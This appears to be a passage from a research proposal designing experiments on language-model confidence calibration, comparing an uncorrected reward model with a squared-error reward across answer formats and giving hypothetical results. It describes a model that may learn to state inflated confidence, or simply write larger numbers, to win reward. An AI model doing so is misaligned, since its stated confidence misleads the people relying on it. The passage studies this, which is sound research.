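Each format needs to be tested with two rewards, one from an uncorrected reward model and one based on the squared error of the number the trained model gives for the fixed answer. On the scale that starts at 50%, the model cannot state lower confidence, so researchers would have to separately analyse answers it no longer favours. Repeating each combination of format and reward three times makes 24 training runs. If each run took a week on one processor, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, 24 processors could finish them all in a week.

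The researchers would test every copy in all four formats, before and after training. Dai and Wang found that a change of scale can alter a model's reports without training, so the tests beforehand are essential. Xia and colleagues offer a wider set of test questions, which vary the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10), the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and the use of verbal labels.

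Suppose the model states 70% confidence on average in every format before training. Suppose also that, after training with the uncorrected reward model, the copy trained on its own choices states 90% when it judges its own choices and 85% when it judges statements, while the copy trained on statements states 75% in both tests. This pattern would fit the claim, because training on one format produces more overconfidence and the excess spreads to the other. If both copies rose to 90% in both tests, the reward would favour high confidence regardless of format, so the format would not be the cause. If the first copy rose to 90% on its own choices but stayed at 70% on statements, training would have strengthened the format's effect without spreading it to statements.

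The model should judge statements made from the options it rejected as well as from its own answers, with equal numbers of true and false statements. If training had only taught the model to write larger numbers, its average probability would then rise above 50%, whereas overconfidence would move its probabilities towards 0% and 100%.
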